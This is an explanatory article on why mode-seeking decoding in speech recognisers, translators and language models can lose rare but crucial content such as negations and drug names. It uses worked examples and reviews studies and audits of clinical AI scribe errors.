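# When the Most Probable Output Loses Rare but Crucial Content

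## How a model turns probabilities into text

Speech recognisers, machine translators and large language models produce text in two stages. A trained model first assigns probabilities to the texts it might output for a given recording, foreign sentence or question. A procedure called decoding then uses those probabilities to produce one text. The obvious method is to look for the text with the highest probability, and this has long been usual in translation and speech recognition.

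The most probable text is often good, but it can leave out a small item that the meaning of the whole depends on (an omission) or put something else in its place (a substitution). Crucial content is a word or short phrase whose loss or change would alter what the user does, such as a drug name, a "not", a dose or an allergy. Drug names are rare in the text models learn from, but even "not", one of the most common words in English, can go missing.

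### Tokens and the product formula

A model builds text from tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) gives the usual vocabulary size as between ten thousand and a hundred thousand tokens. A common word such as "food" is typically one token, while an unusual drug name may need four or five. Another token marks the end of the text.

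For an input $x$ and an output $y$ made of the tokens $y_1$ to $y_T$, the model's probability is a product:

$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},x)$$

Each factor is the probability of one token, given the input and all the tokens before it. Suppose a translation model gives "avoid" a probability of 0.5 as the first token, "food" 0.4 after "avoid", and the end marker 0.9 after "avoid food". The complete output "avoid food" then has probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18.

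No model could store a separate probability for every text. Aboulalaâ counts roughly $10^{470}$ possible texts of a hundred tokens, whereas a hundred next-token distributions contain only a few million numbers. A text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks quickly when those probabilities are below 1. Twenty tokens at 0.9 each give 0.12, so a text may have only about an eighth of the total probability even when every token looks nearly certain.

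The probabilities come from likelihood training. Developers collect inputs with human-written outputs (for a general language model, long stretches of text) and adjust the model's parameters to raise the probability it gives to those outputs. An algorithm does this by lowering the average of $-\log p(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},x)$ over every token in the collection. The average is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. Every token counts equally, so a "not" has the same weight as a "the", and the average doesn't measure whether a statement is true or what its consequences are. A probability of 0.7 is therefore, as Aboulalaâ puts it, an estimated frequency of a token and not a degree of belief in a statement. Developers of chat assistants usually add a phase that rewards preferred answers, which tends to push the probabilities towards 0 or 1 without a matching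 gain in accuracy.

### Greedy search, beam search and sampling

The mode is the output to which the model gives the highest probability. Mode-seeking decoding is any rule that tries to return the mode, exactly or approximately. Researchers mostly call this MAP (maximum a posteriori) decoding.

Greedy search takes the most probable token at each step and never goes back. It is fast but can miss the mode, which is the most probable complete output. Suppose the first word is "take" with probability 0.6 or "swallow" with probability 0.4. After "take", "one" and "two" each have probability 0.5, and after "swallow", "one" has probability 0.9. Greedy search chooses "take" and ends with an output of probability 0.30, although "swallow one" has probability 0.36.

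Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial outputs, say five, extends each of them by every possible token, and keeps the five most probable results. With a beam of two, it would keep both opening words in the last example and find "swallow one". Every added token lowers an output's probability, so implementations commonly divide the output's log-probability by a power of its length. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a range of 0.6 to 1 for the exponent.

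Müller and Sennrich (2021) report in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation* that beam search is the standard decoding method in neural machine translation but frequently fails to find the mode, the most probable output. *On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs* (Trauger and Tewari, 2025) proves that to find the mode, an algorithm that can only query a model for next-token probabilities needs, in the worst case, a number of queries that grows exponentially with output length. A better search would not necessarily give better text, since the mode itself is sometimes a poor output.

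Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, appends it and repeats until it draws the end marker. An output with probability 0.25 therefore appears in about a quarter of the draws. In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) argue that sampling is not a decision rule, because a sample shows something about what the model's distribution contains but gives no reason to prefer that output to the next one drawn. Trauger and Tewari's theorems support this view. They show that plain random sampling is optimal if the aim is to imitate the distribution of human text. If the aim is one correct answer, a rule is suboptimal whenever it has any chance of drawing an inferior output.

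Chat systems mostly sample, with two adjustments. A temperature below 1 shifts probability towards the likeliest tokens. Nucleus sampling cuts off the unlikely tail by keeping only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.95. Aboulalaâ reports that beam search had disappeared from conversational systems by 2026, though it remains well suited to translation and speech recognition, where the input largely determines the output. Developers who build on a commercial model cannot always choose the decoding settings. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* recommends leaving the temperature at 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse results. With a later model, the service ignores any custom temperature or nucleus threshold, according to Google's documentation page *Gemini 3.6 Flash*. A hospital that builds a translation tool on such a model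 has to use the vendor's settings.

### An example in which the mode reverses the meaning

In an invented example, a translation model receives a sentence from a medicine leaflet that means "do not take it with food" and divides its probability among five possible translations.

| Output | Probability | Keeps the negation? |
|---|---|---|
| take it with food | 0.30 | no |
| do not take it with food | 0.25 | yes |
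| never take it with food | 0.20 | yes |
| you must not take it with food | 0.15 | yes |
| avoid taking it with food | 0.10 | yes |

The four outputs that include the negation have a total probability of 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.70. The most probable output is the only one that omits it, so a patient who follows that output does the opposite of what the leaflet says.

Each output opens with a different word, so if the later tokens follow with certainty, the first token determines the whole output. Greedy search picks "take" and produces "take it with food". Beam search on the uncorrected probabilities returns the same sentence at any width, and so would an exact search, because that sentence is the most probable output. A length correction with an exponent of 1 would happen to fix this case, because the six words of "do not take it with food" score −0.23, better than the −0.30 for the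 four words of "take it with food". But the correction favours longer text whatever it means, so on another leaflet it could favour a "not" that does not belong there. A single random sample keeps the negation seven times in ten.

Is the mode, then, simply a bad choice? It is the best possible choice under one particular way of keeping score. Let an output $h$ earn 1 point if it matches the correct text $y$ word for word and 0 points otherwise. Taking the model's probabilities at face value, the expected score of $h$ is

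$$\sum_{y}p(y\mid x)\,\mathbf{1}[h=y]=p(h\mid x)$$

since every term except $y=h$ vanishes. The output with the highest expected score is therefore the output with the highest probability. In the food example "take it with food" has a 30% chance of matching exactly, and nothing else does better. Eikema and Aziz make the same identification and add that translation researchers themselves reject exact matching whenever they evaluate a system, because a sentence has many acceptable translations.

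Exact-match scoring gives every wrong output a 0. If the correct text is "do not take it with food", the harmless rewording "never take it with food" scores 0, and so does "take it with food", which drops the "not". The mode is guaranteed to have the highest expected score only because all wrong outputs score the same. Under any score that rates some wrong outputs above others, a different output will have a higher expected score for some set of probabilities.

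Counting errors word by word does not solve the problem in the example. Word error rate, the usual measure in speech recognition, is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. If the correct transcript is "do not take it with food", the output "take it with food" has two deletions in six words, a rate of 33%. "Never take it with food" also has two errors. "Avoid taking it with food" has three, so a faithful rewording scores worse than the dangerous sentence.

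Still, word errors are closer than whole-sentence matches to what users of a recogniser care about. Recognisers usually choose the output least likely to contain any error, but their builders judge them by the share of wrong words, an inconsistency that *Does the cost function matter in Bayes decision rule?* (2012) describes as well known. The effect of this mismatch depends on the model's confidence.

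### When the mode is safe under other scores

Schlüter, Scharrenbach and colleagues (2005), in *Bayes risk minimization using metric loss functions*, proved that a mode with more than half of the probability remains the best choice under a much wider class of scores. The loss $L$ must behave like a distance, meaning that it is zero only for identical texts, is the same in both directions, and obeys the triangle inequality (going through a third text is never shorter than going directly). The number of word edits between two texts is such a loss.

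The reason takes only a few lines. Call the mode $m$ and compare it with any other output $h$. When $m$ is the correct text, choosing $h$ costs an extra $L(h,m)$. When some other text is correct, choosing $h$ can save at most $L(h,m)$, by the triangle inequality. The expected extra loss from choosing $h$ is therefore at least

$$p(m\mid x)\,L(h,m)-\bigl(1-p(m\mid x)\bigr)L(h,m)=\bigl(2p(m\mid x)-1\bigr)L(h,m)$$

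and this is positive whenever $p(m\mid x)$ exceeds 1/2. In the food example the mode has only 0.30, so the guarantee does not apply. Nor does it apply to a loss that treats a dropped "not" as worse than an added one, because such a loss differs between the two directions.

Real systems vary greatly in how often they meet the condition. Schlüter and colleagues derived a further condition for modes with probability below one half. On a speech recognition task with a low error rate, nearly two thirds of the test utterances met one condition or the other. For those utterances, switching from the mode to a rule that minimises expected word errors would not change the output.

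Translation systems can spread probability over a very large number of outputs. Eikema and Aziz drew 1,000 samples per sentence from systems translating between English and German, Sinhala or Nepali, then added up the probabilities of the distinct translations. The total averaged between 16.4% and 57.8% on held-out text from the training domain, depending on the language pair, and less than 1% on test text for Sinhala and Nepali. For nearly half of the English-to-German test sentences, all 1,000 samples were different. Those systems date from 2020, and newer ones may well concentrate probability more. But an output's probability is still the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a twenty-token output can hold more than half of the probability only if the geometric mean of its token probabilities is above about 0.966.

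### Faithful to intent

An output is faithful to intent when it keeps what the speaker or author meant and what the reader needs. A transcript can leave out the speaker's "um" and still be faithful. In the example, "never take it with food" can also be faithful, but "take it with food" is not, even though it shares four words with the correct sentence.

Some cases are borderline. "Avoid taking it with food" is softer than "do not take it with food", and a pharmacist might want the stronger form, but a patient who follows either sentence does the same thing, so the difference is one of tone, not crucial content. In another borderline case, a doctor says "fifty" but means "fifteen". A speech recogniser that writes "fifty" has transcribed the speech correctly, and only a check against the patient's record would expose the error.

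Trauger and Tewari conclude that user intent should determine the decoding strategy, but they distinguish only between wanting a correct answer and wanting fresh text. A patient with a leaflet wants a correct answer, yet a decoding rule designed for correct answers can still produce the wrong sentence if "correct" means an exact match.

### Split, minority and near-zero probability

How well a decoding rule can preserve crucial content depends on the total probability of all outputs that keep it. This total is $P(C\mid x)$, where $C$ is the set of those outputs. *Semantic uncertainty in advanced decoding methods for LLM generation* (2025) describes the same kind of sum for texts that share a meaning. In the food example, $P(C\mid x)$ is 0.70.

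In **split probability**, $P(C\mid x)$ is above one half but is divided among several wordings, so the mode lacks the content, as in the food example. This can happen only when the mode has a probability below one half, because otherwise the remaining outputs could not total more than one half.

In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) showed this effect in GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early language models from OpenAI. They used multiple-choice questions and took the listed answer with the highest probability as the model's choice. When the question was which North American nation has the most people, GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". When the researchers replaced "USA" with "U.S. of A.", "Canada" had the higher probability, because the rarer spelling had lost probability to other names for the same country.

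To correct for this, Holtzman and colleagues divided each answer's probability by the probability of the same words after a generic prompt. The largest GPT-3 model's accuracy rose from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, but fell from 73.5% to 63.3% on the easier part of ARC, another set of science questions. So competing wordings are probably not the whole explanation.

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, a 2023 reply, points out that probability on unlisted strings cannot change the choice if it totals less than the gap between the top two listed answers. In the food example, the other three negated wordings hold 0.45, well above the 0.05 gap between "take it with food" and "do not take it with food".

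The remedy for split probability is to count outputs by meaning instead of exact wording. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin, 2026) presents a question-answering system that groups finished answers by meaning and adds up the probabilities in each group before deciding whether to answer. Minimum Bayes risk decoding has a related aim but does not form explicit groups. It favours the output that is most similar on average to the other likely ones.

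In the **minority probability** case, the crucial content has a substantial share of the probability, but less than half in total. Suppose a doctor dictates "start hydroxyzine", an antihistamine, and the speech recogniser gives "hydralazine", a blood-pressure drug, a probability of 0.65, "hydroxyzine" 0.30 and other names 0.05 (the figures are invented). Adding up the probabilities of different wordings does not help, because 0.30 is already the total for the correct drug. If both mistakes were equally harmful, "hydralazine" would be the best choice given these probabilities. To act differently, a system needs something beyond the probabilities, such as an estimate of the harm each mix-up would do, or a rule to ask the doctor when a second drug name is also likely.

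The mode sometimes contains minority content. If the recogniser had given the correct name a probability of 0.40 and two wrong names 0.35 and 0.25, the mode would have kept the correct name, because the remaining 0.60 was split between the two errors.

A model may give the crucial content a **near-zero probability**. For example, a new drug, "lorvastin" (an invented name), might come on the market after the recogniser's training data ended. The recogniser writes "lovastatin", a familiar older cholesterol drug, and gives the correct name a probability of 0.0001. The correct name then has about a 10% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 samples. A rule that chooses among sampled outputs cannot choose a name that was never sampled, and even a steep penalty for errors has almost no effect at such a low probability. The name has to come from elsewhere, such as the patient's list of prescriptions,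 or a separate check has to compare the output with the source and detect the error.

Drawing many samples is a rough way to tell which case applies, provided the system samples from the model's own probabilities, without lowering the temperature or cutting off the tail. A hundred samples of the food sentence would contain the negation about 70 times, give or take five. In the other two cases, a hundred samples would contain "hydroxyzine" about 30 times and "lorvastin" almost certainly not at all. A user who does not already know the right answer can treat the disagreement among samples in the first two cases as a warning. In the third case, the samples may all contain "lovastatin", and the user could not tell this agreement from confidence in a correct transcript.

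## How often drug names, negations and numbers are lost

Most measurements of lost crucial content come from medicine, and many of them concern AI scribes. These programs record a consultation, transcribe it with a speech recogniser and use a language model to turn the transcript into a clinical note. The recogniser can transcribe a drug name wrongly. The language model can drop or distort something that the transcript had right, or invent something that nobody said. Published error rates often combine these errors, and they depend a good deal on how the researchers counted.

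### What word error rate hides

Suppose a doctor dictates 100 words, among them "do not take it with food", and the recogniser drops the "not" but writes the other 99 words correctly. The transcript has no substitutions, one deletion and no insertions, so its word error rate (WER) is

$$\frac{0+1+0}{100}=1\%$$

If the recogniser had dropped a "the" instead, the word error rate (WER) would also be 1%. A transcript that loses two "the"s but keeps the "not" has a WER of 2%, so it scores worse than the one that loses only the "not".

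Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025), in *WER is Unaware*, tested how well WER tracks clinical harm. They used 298 patient utterances that commercial recognisers had got wrong, some from telephone calls after cataract surgery and the rest from mock consultations in general practice. Two clinicians compared the correct and faulty versions of each utterance and judged whether the error would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition. They agreed on 79% at first and settled the rest by discussion. They judged most of the errors harmless. WER and the other automatic scores generally differed little between the harmless errors and those with a significant clinical impact, though scores that compare meaning separated the two somewhat better.

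The sample can't be used to estimate how common serious errors are, because the researchers left out every correctly transcribed utterance and deliberately added some with high error rates. The average WER was about 50%, on utterances of about eleven words. The weak link between WER and harm was therefore found in badly transcribed speech. The argument that WER is a poor measure when a single "not" is lost from otherwise clean text rests mostly on the arithmetic above.

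One fix is to count errors only on the words that matter. *MedWER* (Behling, 2026) does this with a fixed list of 19,373 drugs, diagnoses, symptoms and causes of injury. A program removes everything not on the list from both the correct transcript and the recogniser's output, then computes the error rate on what remains. A name of several words counts as one unit, so "insulin lispro" in place of "insulin glargine" is a full error even though "insulin" is right.

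Behling scored several small speech recognisers on two public test sets. Eka contains medical recordings in accented English with many drug names, and PriMock57 contains 57 mock consultations between British doctors and actors.

| Recogniser | Eka, all words | Eka, medical terms | PriMock57, all words | PriMock57, medical terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshine base | 22.3% | 30.6% | 20.2% | 25.2% |
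| Whisper base.en | 23.0% | 30.8% | 19.1% | 23.4% |
| MedASR | 17.9% | 18.6% | 42.8% | 24.5% |

Only 2.7% of the words in PriMock57 are medical terms, so a recogniser could get every one of them wrong and add less than three points to its WER. WER can also make a model look worse at medical terms than it is. In the table, MedASR, which was trained on physicians' dictation, has more than twice Whisper's WER on conversation, but the two are about equally good at the medical terms (each figure has a margin of error of nearly three points).

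The list contains no bare numbers and has no category for negation, so dropping a "not" or turning 15 mg into 50 mg doesn't change a recogniser's medical score. Behling also checked the list against British Columbia's drug-benefit file and found that it contains about 79% of the words in the file's generic names. The missing words are mostly from the names of discontinued drugs, additives and herbal products, but the score doesn't count errors on any of them.

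### Rare words and names

The clearest figures on word frequency come from a study of speech synthesis. Developers often test a synthesiser by having a recogniser transcribe its output. In *Measuring the Verifier's Floor*, Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) measured how many of the apparent errors were the recogniser's own by running it on human recordings of the same sentences. The recordings came from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, and FLEURS, a set of read sentences with more names and numbers. The table gives the results for OWSM v3.1, the recogniser they tested.

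| Frequency in English, per million words | LibriSpeech words | Missed | FLEURS words | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common (above about 30) | 7,930 | 1.5% | 3,096 | 3.2% |
| Medium (about 3 to 30) | 1,319 | 4.7% | 619 | 7.8% |
| Rare (about 0.3 to 3) | 783 | 8.9% | 185 | 27.0% |
| Very rare (below about 0.3) | 380 | 32.9% | 60 | 66.7% |

Very rare words make up less than 4% of the LibriSpeech words in the table but about a third of the misses. The researchers chose many of the sentences because they were full of rare words, so the share would be smaller in ordinary text. The FLEURS figure of 66.7% is based on only 60 words.

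For 54% of the LibriSpeech words that OWSM missed, at least one of two other recognisers wrote the word correctly from the same recording. Most of these words were probably clear enough to hear, although a recogniser can also guess a word from its context. Some of the other misses are due to spelling, since the study's matching rule counts a word as missed if the recogniser writes "himself" where the reader said "hisself".

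The other two recognisers did no better overall on very rare LibriSpeech words. Whisper large-v3-turbo missed 31.8% of them and wav2vec 2.0 missed 30.3%. Wav2vec 2.0 ran without a language model, so it had less built-in bias towards familiar words. It may have misspelled unfamiliar ones. So a preference for common phrases is unlikely to be the only reason recognisers lose rare words.

Drug names such as "hydroxyzine" probably belong in the lowest band, but these results do not include an error rate for them because audiobooks contain archaic words and characters' names rather than prescriptions.

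Commercial recognisers now handle everyday names fairly well. Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues streamed 106 scripted English messages to eleven current systems in October and November 2026 (*Beyond Word Error Rate*, 2026). The systems transcribed 81% to 95% of the words in names correctly, compared with 88% to 97% of other words. Every system did worse on names, but only Deepgram's gap, 9.7 percentage points, was statistically clear after correction for the number of comparisons. No gap was statistically clear for the messages recorded in a quiet room.

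The names were ones like "Maria" and "Notion", and one person read all the messages. Only 183 of the 10,776 words were in names, so even Deepgram's gap adds 0.2 points to its WER. A buyer who compares systems by WER would hardly notice the gap.

### Negations and numbers

"Not" may be easy to miss in speech despite being common, because it is short, often unstressed, and reduced to a consonant or two in "don't" or "isn't". In *Beyond WER*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how noise affects it. They took 272 simulated medical interviews, added background noise at three levels, transcribed every version with OpenAI's Whisper large-v3, and passed the transcripts to a language model that filled in a structured record. They kept the language model's settings the same, so any change in the record came from a change in the transcript.

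The negation error rate is the share of interviews in which the transcript reverses the status of at least one clinically relevant item, for example by turning "no fever" into "fever". An automated judge compared each finished record with a physician-checked reference and classed the record as unsafe if it contained an error that could plausibly raise the patient's risk. The results below are for steady noise from offices, cafeterias and traffic. A lower decibel figure means louder noise relative to the speech.

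| Condition | WER | Interviews with a reversed negation | Unsafe records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean recording | 16.5% | 19.1% | 13.6% |
| Noise at 15 dB | 17.3% | 20.2% | 27.2% |
| Noise at 10 dB | 18.0% | 26.1% | 25.7% |
| Noise at 5 dB | 20.6% | 39.7% | 40.4% |

Between the clean recording and the loudest noise, word error rate (WER) rose by about four points, while the share of interviews with a reversed negation doubled. When the noise was other people talking, that share reached 51.1% at 5 dB, but WER also rose to 54.7%, which would have made it clear that the transcript was poor.

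The 19.1% rate on clean recordings is the share of interviews with at least one reversed negation, not the share of negations reversed. The interviews last over eleven minutes on average, and doctors ask about many symptoms that the patient doesn't have, so even a low error rate per negation can affect many interviews. For example, if an interview contained 30 negated items (an invented figure) and each had an independent 0.7% chance of reversal, the chance of at least one reversal would be $1-0.993^{30}\approx 0.19$.

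Mild noise doubled the number of unsafe records, from 37 to 74. Interviews with a reversed negation rose only from 52 to 55, so negations can hardly explain the increase. Jiang and colleagues give examples of other small changes that could contribute, such as "two hours" becoming "two days", or "3 or 4 flights of stairs" becoming "three or four steps".

Error counts can also overstate how often systems get numbers wrong. Mansoor and colleagues scored text exactly as the user receives it, so "seven" counted as an error where the script had "7". Three of the eleven systems wrote between 45% and 68% of such numbers as words. These switches between digits and words made up 16% of all English errors by OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe, although it had recognized the numbers correctly. A count of wrong numbers is hard to interpret unless the researchers first converted both texts to the same format,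 as Behling did.

The main studies of negation in machine translation predate the large language models that people now use for translation, so their error rates are out of date. *It's Not a Non-Issue* (Hossain, Anastasopoulos and colleagues, 2020) tested systems in 17 translation directions and found that quality could fall by more than 60% on sentences with a negation. *Revisiting Negation in Neural Machine Translation* (Tang, Rönchen and colleagues, 2021) had people check whether each negation was translated correctly. The systems got 95.7% right from English into German and 91.7% from Chinese into English. The most common error was leaving the negation out, which is the same failure as in the food example when the sentence still reads well.

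### Errors in clinical notes

Patients in England have reported similar losses from AI scribes in actual use. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, recounts cases from the patient watchdog Healthwatch England that the *Guardian* published. One scribe dropped the "null" from the test result "null demyelination", which meant no damage to the sheath around the nerves. Another replaced a prescribed drug with one that had a similar name, and a third left out an instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine. A fourth scribe's summary told a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

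Cases like these show that the errors happen, but not how often. Healthwatch's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) does not give a rate either. Healthwatch collected 44 stories from people who chose to respond, and it states that nobody yet knows whether scribes make more or fewer errors than clinicians who write their own notes. Some of the stories were favourable, including one from a patient who found the clinic's letter more accurate than earlier ones.

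The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes a more systematic test. The province's purchasing agency sent the same two simulated recordings to every company that wanted to sell scribes to Ontario's health services, and medical professionals compared the notes with the recordings. Of the 20 systems that won approval, 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and six did so in both. Nine fabricated content, such as a referral for therapy or the statement that the doctor had found no masses. Accuracy counted for 4% of a bidder's score, and a company could score zero on it and still win approval.

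The 60% figure for wrong drugs is the share of systems that made the error, and two recordings are too few to estimate an error rate per prescription. The tools are also old by now, since the purchasing arrangement took effect in April 2025. The notes tested were raw drafts, which a doctor is supposed to read before they enter the record. Guidelines in Ontario told doctors to do so, but the software did not make them confirm that they had. Another weakness of the test favours the companies, because they produced the notes on their own premises and could have run a recording several times before choosing which note to submit.

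BMJ Future Health's *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (2025) is more reassuring, reporting high accuracy overall but large differences between products. It advises clinicians to check for omitted medications and psychosocial details, two kinds of content that the Ontario systems often got wrong.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) report the largest recent audit in *One note in three*. They ran 142 consultations, none with a real patient, through three commercial scribes and obtained 565 notes, most of them in August 2026. A language model searched every note in twelve separate passes and flagged 5,898 possible errors as important enough to pursue. Two models from different developers then tried to refute each one using the note and the transcript, and a third model settled disagreements. The 618 findings that survived include repeats, and the researchers estimate that they amount to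 about 265 distinct errors. Of the 565 notes, 177 (31.3%) had at least one surviving finding.

The largest group of errors concerned allergies and medication. A doctor told a patient to take up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, and the note recorded 500 mg, half the maximum dose. Another note replaced ibuprofen with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. In a third, the skin cream Cetraben became cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, and the scribe recorded an aspirin allergy. If a doctor believed that note, a patient with a heart attack might not get aspirin. Some notes also got negations wrong, recording that a patient denied swelling and redness when the patient had reported inflamed knees.

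Some of the errors may be less common in a hospital, where the scribe usually has access to the patient's record. The products in this audit had no such access, and they often made up a name, a sex or a date. Excluding those errors, the share of faulty notes falls from 31.3% to 24.8%.

Fox and colleagues did not audit human notes, but they cite a study by Palm and colleagues (2025), who worked with the vendor of an AI scribe and found invented content in 31% of the scribe's notes and 20% of physicians' notes on the same encounters. If that comparison is roughly right, a good part of the errors that reviewers find in AI notes would also appear in human notes.

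### The effect of the counting standard

Fox and colleagues then showed how much their result depended on the instructions to the reviewing models. They had one of the models review 115 of the notes again, with 1,295 candidate errors, changing only the instruction. The original instruction was to reject a candidate if there was any defensible reason to do so. The new one was to keep it if a reasonable reviewer would want a correction before signing the note.

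| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates upheld | Notes with an error | Omissions among the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% | 22.3% |
| Second model, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% | 33.9% |
| Full panel, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% | 23.9% |
| First model, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% | 28.2% |

So "one note in three" could have been "more than half" with a different model, or "nearly all" with a stricter standard for a good note. Two clinicians checked samples from the full audit. They agreed with 32 of the 33 findings the panel had upheld, which suggests that few of the 618 are false alarms. But they considered all 13 of the rejected candidates in their samples to be real errors. Either the panel rejected many real errors or clinicians tend to accept whatever a reviewer flags, and the samples are too small to show which. The first explanation seems at least partly right, since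 the panel had instructions to reject anything debatable.

The share of errors that are omissions also varies widely between audits. In the full audit, omissions were 23.1% of the findings, wrong content 33.5% and additions 29.3%. Fox and colleagues list much higher omission shares from earlier audits: 54% and 83% for the two products that Biro and colleagues (2025) tested, 76.3% in a comparison of five platforms by Anderson and colleagues (2025), and 86.3% in notes that Kernberg and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT-4 write from transcripts.

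Part of the gap arises because omissions are hard to prove. A wrong dose is easy to check against the transcript, and the panel upheld 32.2% of the candidates of that kind. A reviewer can call something an omission only after deciding that it belonged in the note, and the panel upheld only 6.1% of candidate omissions. The researchers looked at 40 rejected omissions and found that the panel had rejected ten because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note.

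Strictness does not explain the whole difference, because the share of omissions only ranges from 22% to 34% across the four standards in the table, well short of 54%. The rest may come from the products or from how each team looked for errors. Shares of errors are also hard to compare, because the share of omissions falls whenever a team finds more inventions, even if the number of omissions stays the same. The results agree better when counted by notes. Fox and colleagues found a verified omission in 15.4% of notes, and Taylor and colleagues (2026), who asked physicians to assess 356 of their own AI-drafted notes, found accidental omissions in 18%.

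### What the error rates reveal about decoding

The audits measure the loss of crucial content but do not establish whether mode-seeking decoding caused it. The Auditor General, Healthwatch, and Fox and colleagues judged finished notes, and none of them reports how any product turns probabilities into text. Fox and colleagues could not obtain version numbers.

Some causes lie outside decoding. Many recognisers receive audio only after it has passed through a speech detector, a small program that decides which parts contain speech. When Mansoor and colleagues ran Whisper with a detector that discarded audio it classified as silence, its WER on whispered messages rose from 10.1% to 51.4%. With another model, Qwen3-ASR, less aggressive speech detection cut the share of missing whispered words from 32.2% to 5.7%. If the detector discards the audio containing a "not", the model has no sound to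 recover it from, whatever the decoding rule.

The audit by Fox and colleagues also partly separates mishearing errors from summarising errors. Two of the scribes worked from audio, but the third, Scribe A, received the correct transcript as text. Scribe A could not mishear anything, yet 21.3% of its notes contained a verified error. In 53 findings, all from Scribe A, the note left out a likely diagnosis that the doctor had told the patient. Those losses happened in the summarising step. The other two scribes' errors are harder to trace. "Cetirizine" for "Cetraben" looks like a mishearing, but the language model could also have replaced an unfamiliar brand name with a familiar drug.

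Even in the summarising step, decoding is only one possible cause of a missing diagnosis. The language model may have given a high probability to notes without a diagnosis because its instructions asked for a certain format. In that case, almost any decoding rule would have produced such a note.

For speech recognisers, we at least know the decoding rule, because Borodin and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues, and Behling all used greedy search. But none of them tried a second rule on the same recordings, so their error rates do not show how many of the errors greedy search caused. To find that out, a researcher would have to keep the model and recordings fixed, change only the decoding rule, and check the probability the model gave to the correct word. If a recogniser writes "hydralazine" when the doctor said "hydroxyzine", the transcript alone does not show whether the model gave the correct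 name a minority of the probability or almost none.

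## What likelihood training does to rare words

If a recogniser gives "hydroxyzine" almost no probability when a doctor has just said it, the cause may lie in training. Likelihood training discourages a model from ruling out even rare words that people really write, because the loss grows without limit as the probability the model gives such a word approaches zero. Rare words can still lose probability because the model sees few examples of them, and because later stages of training often use a different objective.

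### What the loss rewards

In a given context, let $p(y)$ be the frequency with which people continue with token $y$, and let $q(y)$ be the model's probability for it. The expected training loss, called the cross-entropy, has two parts:

$$-\sum_y p(y)\log q(y)=-\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)+\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The first part is the entropy of the data, which does not depend on the model. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, written $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, which is never negative and is zero only when $q$ equals $p$ for every token. So a sufficiently flexible model, trained to the minimum on unlimited data, reproduces the true frequencies. If "hydroxyzine" comes next in one case out of a thousand, the model gives it a probability of 0.001.

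The KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. Likelihood training minimises the forward divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, which averages over what people write, while the reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, averages over what the model writes. The table compares them for a word with a true probability of 0.001, treating all other words as one alternative.

| Model's probability for the word | Forward divergence | Reverse divergence |
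|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0059 | 0.0010 |
| 0.000000000001 | 0.0197 | 0.0010 |
| 0 | infinite | 0.0010 |

A model that minimised the reverse divergence could drop the word altogether, and the divergence would rise by 0.0010. The forward divergence grows without limit as the model's probability for the word approaches zero, so minimising it does not push a model towards the mode. Consistent with this, samples from Eikema and Aziz's translation systems matched the word statistics of human translations fairly well.

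### Few examples and little weight

The forward penalty has no upper limit, but it is small unless the error is extreme. Suppose "hydroxyzine" appears once per 100,000 tokens, and the model's probability for it, where it is correct, falls from 0.3 to 0.0003. The loss rises by $\ln 1000\approx 6.9$ at each occurrence, but by only 0.000069 on average over all tokens. If "the" makes up one token in twenty, the model could offset the whole increase by raising its probability for "the", where that is correct, from 0.5 to 0.5007. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) gives a related reason for the mistakes models make when copying long runs of data into code: a low average loss per token does not guarantee that any particular long output is exactly right.

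Rare words together have a large effect on the loss because there are so many of them. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) showed that plain gradient descent reduces the loss on infrequent words more slowly than on frequent ones. Adam, the optimisation method most language model developers use or adapt, suffers less from this problem. Slow learning of rare words is therefore probably a smaller problem in practice than plain gradient descent would suggest.

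An optimiser cannot make up for missing examples. A name that appears on average once per billion tokens has a 37% chance of being absent from a collection of a billion tokens. If it appears two or three times, the model has few examples from which to learn when the name is correct.

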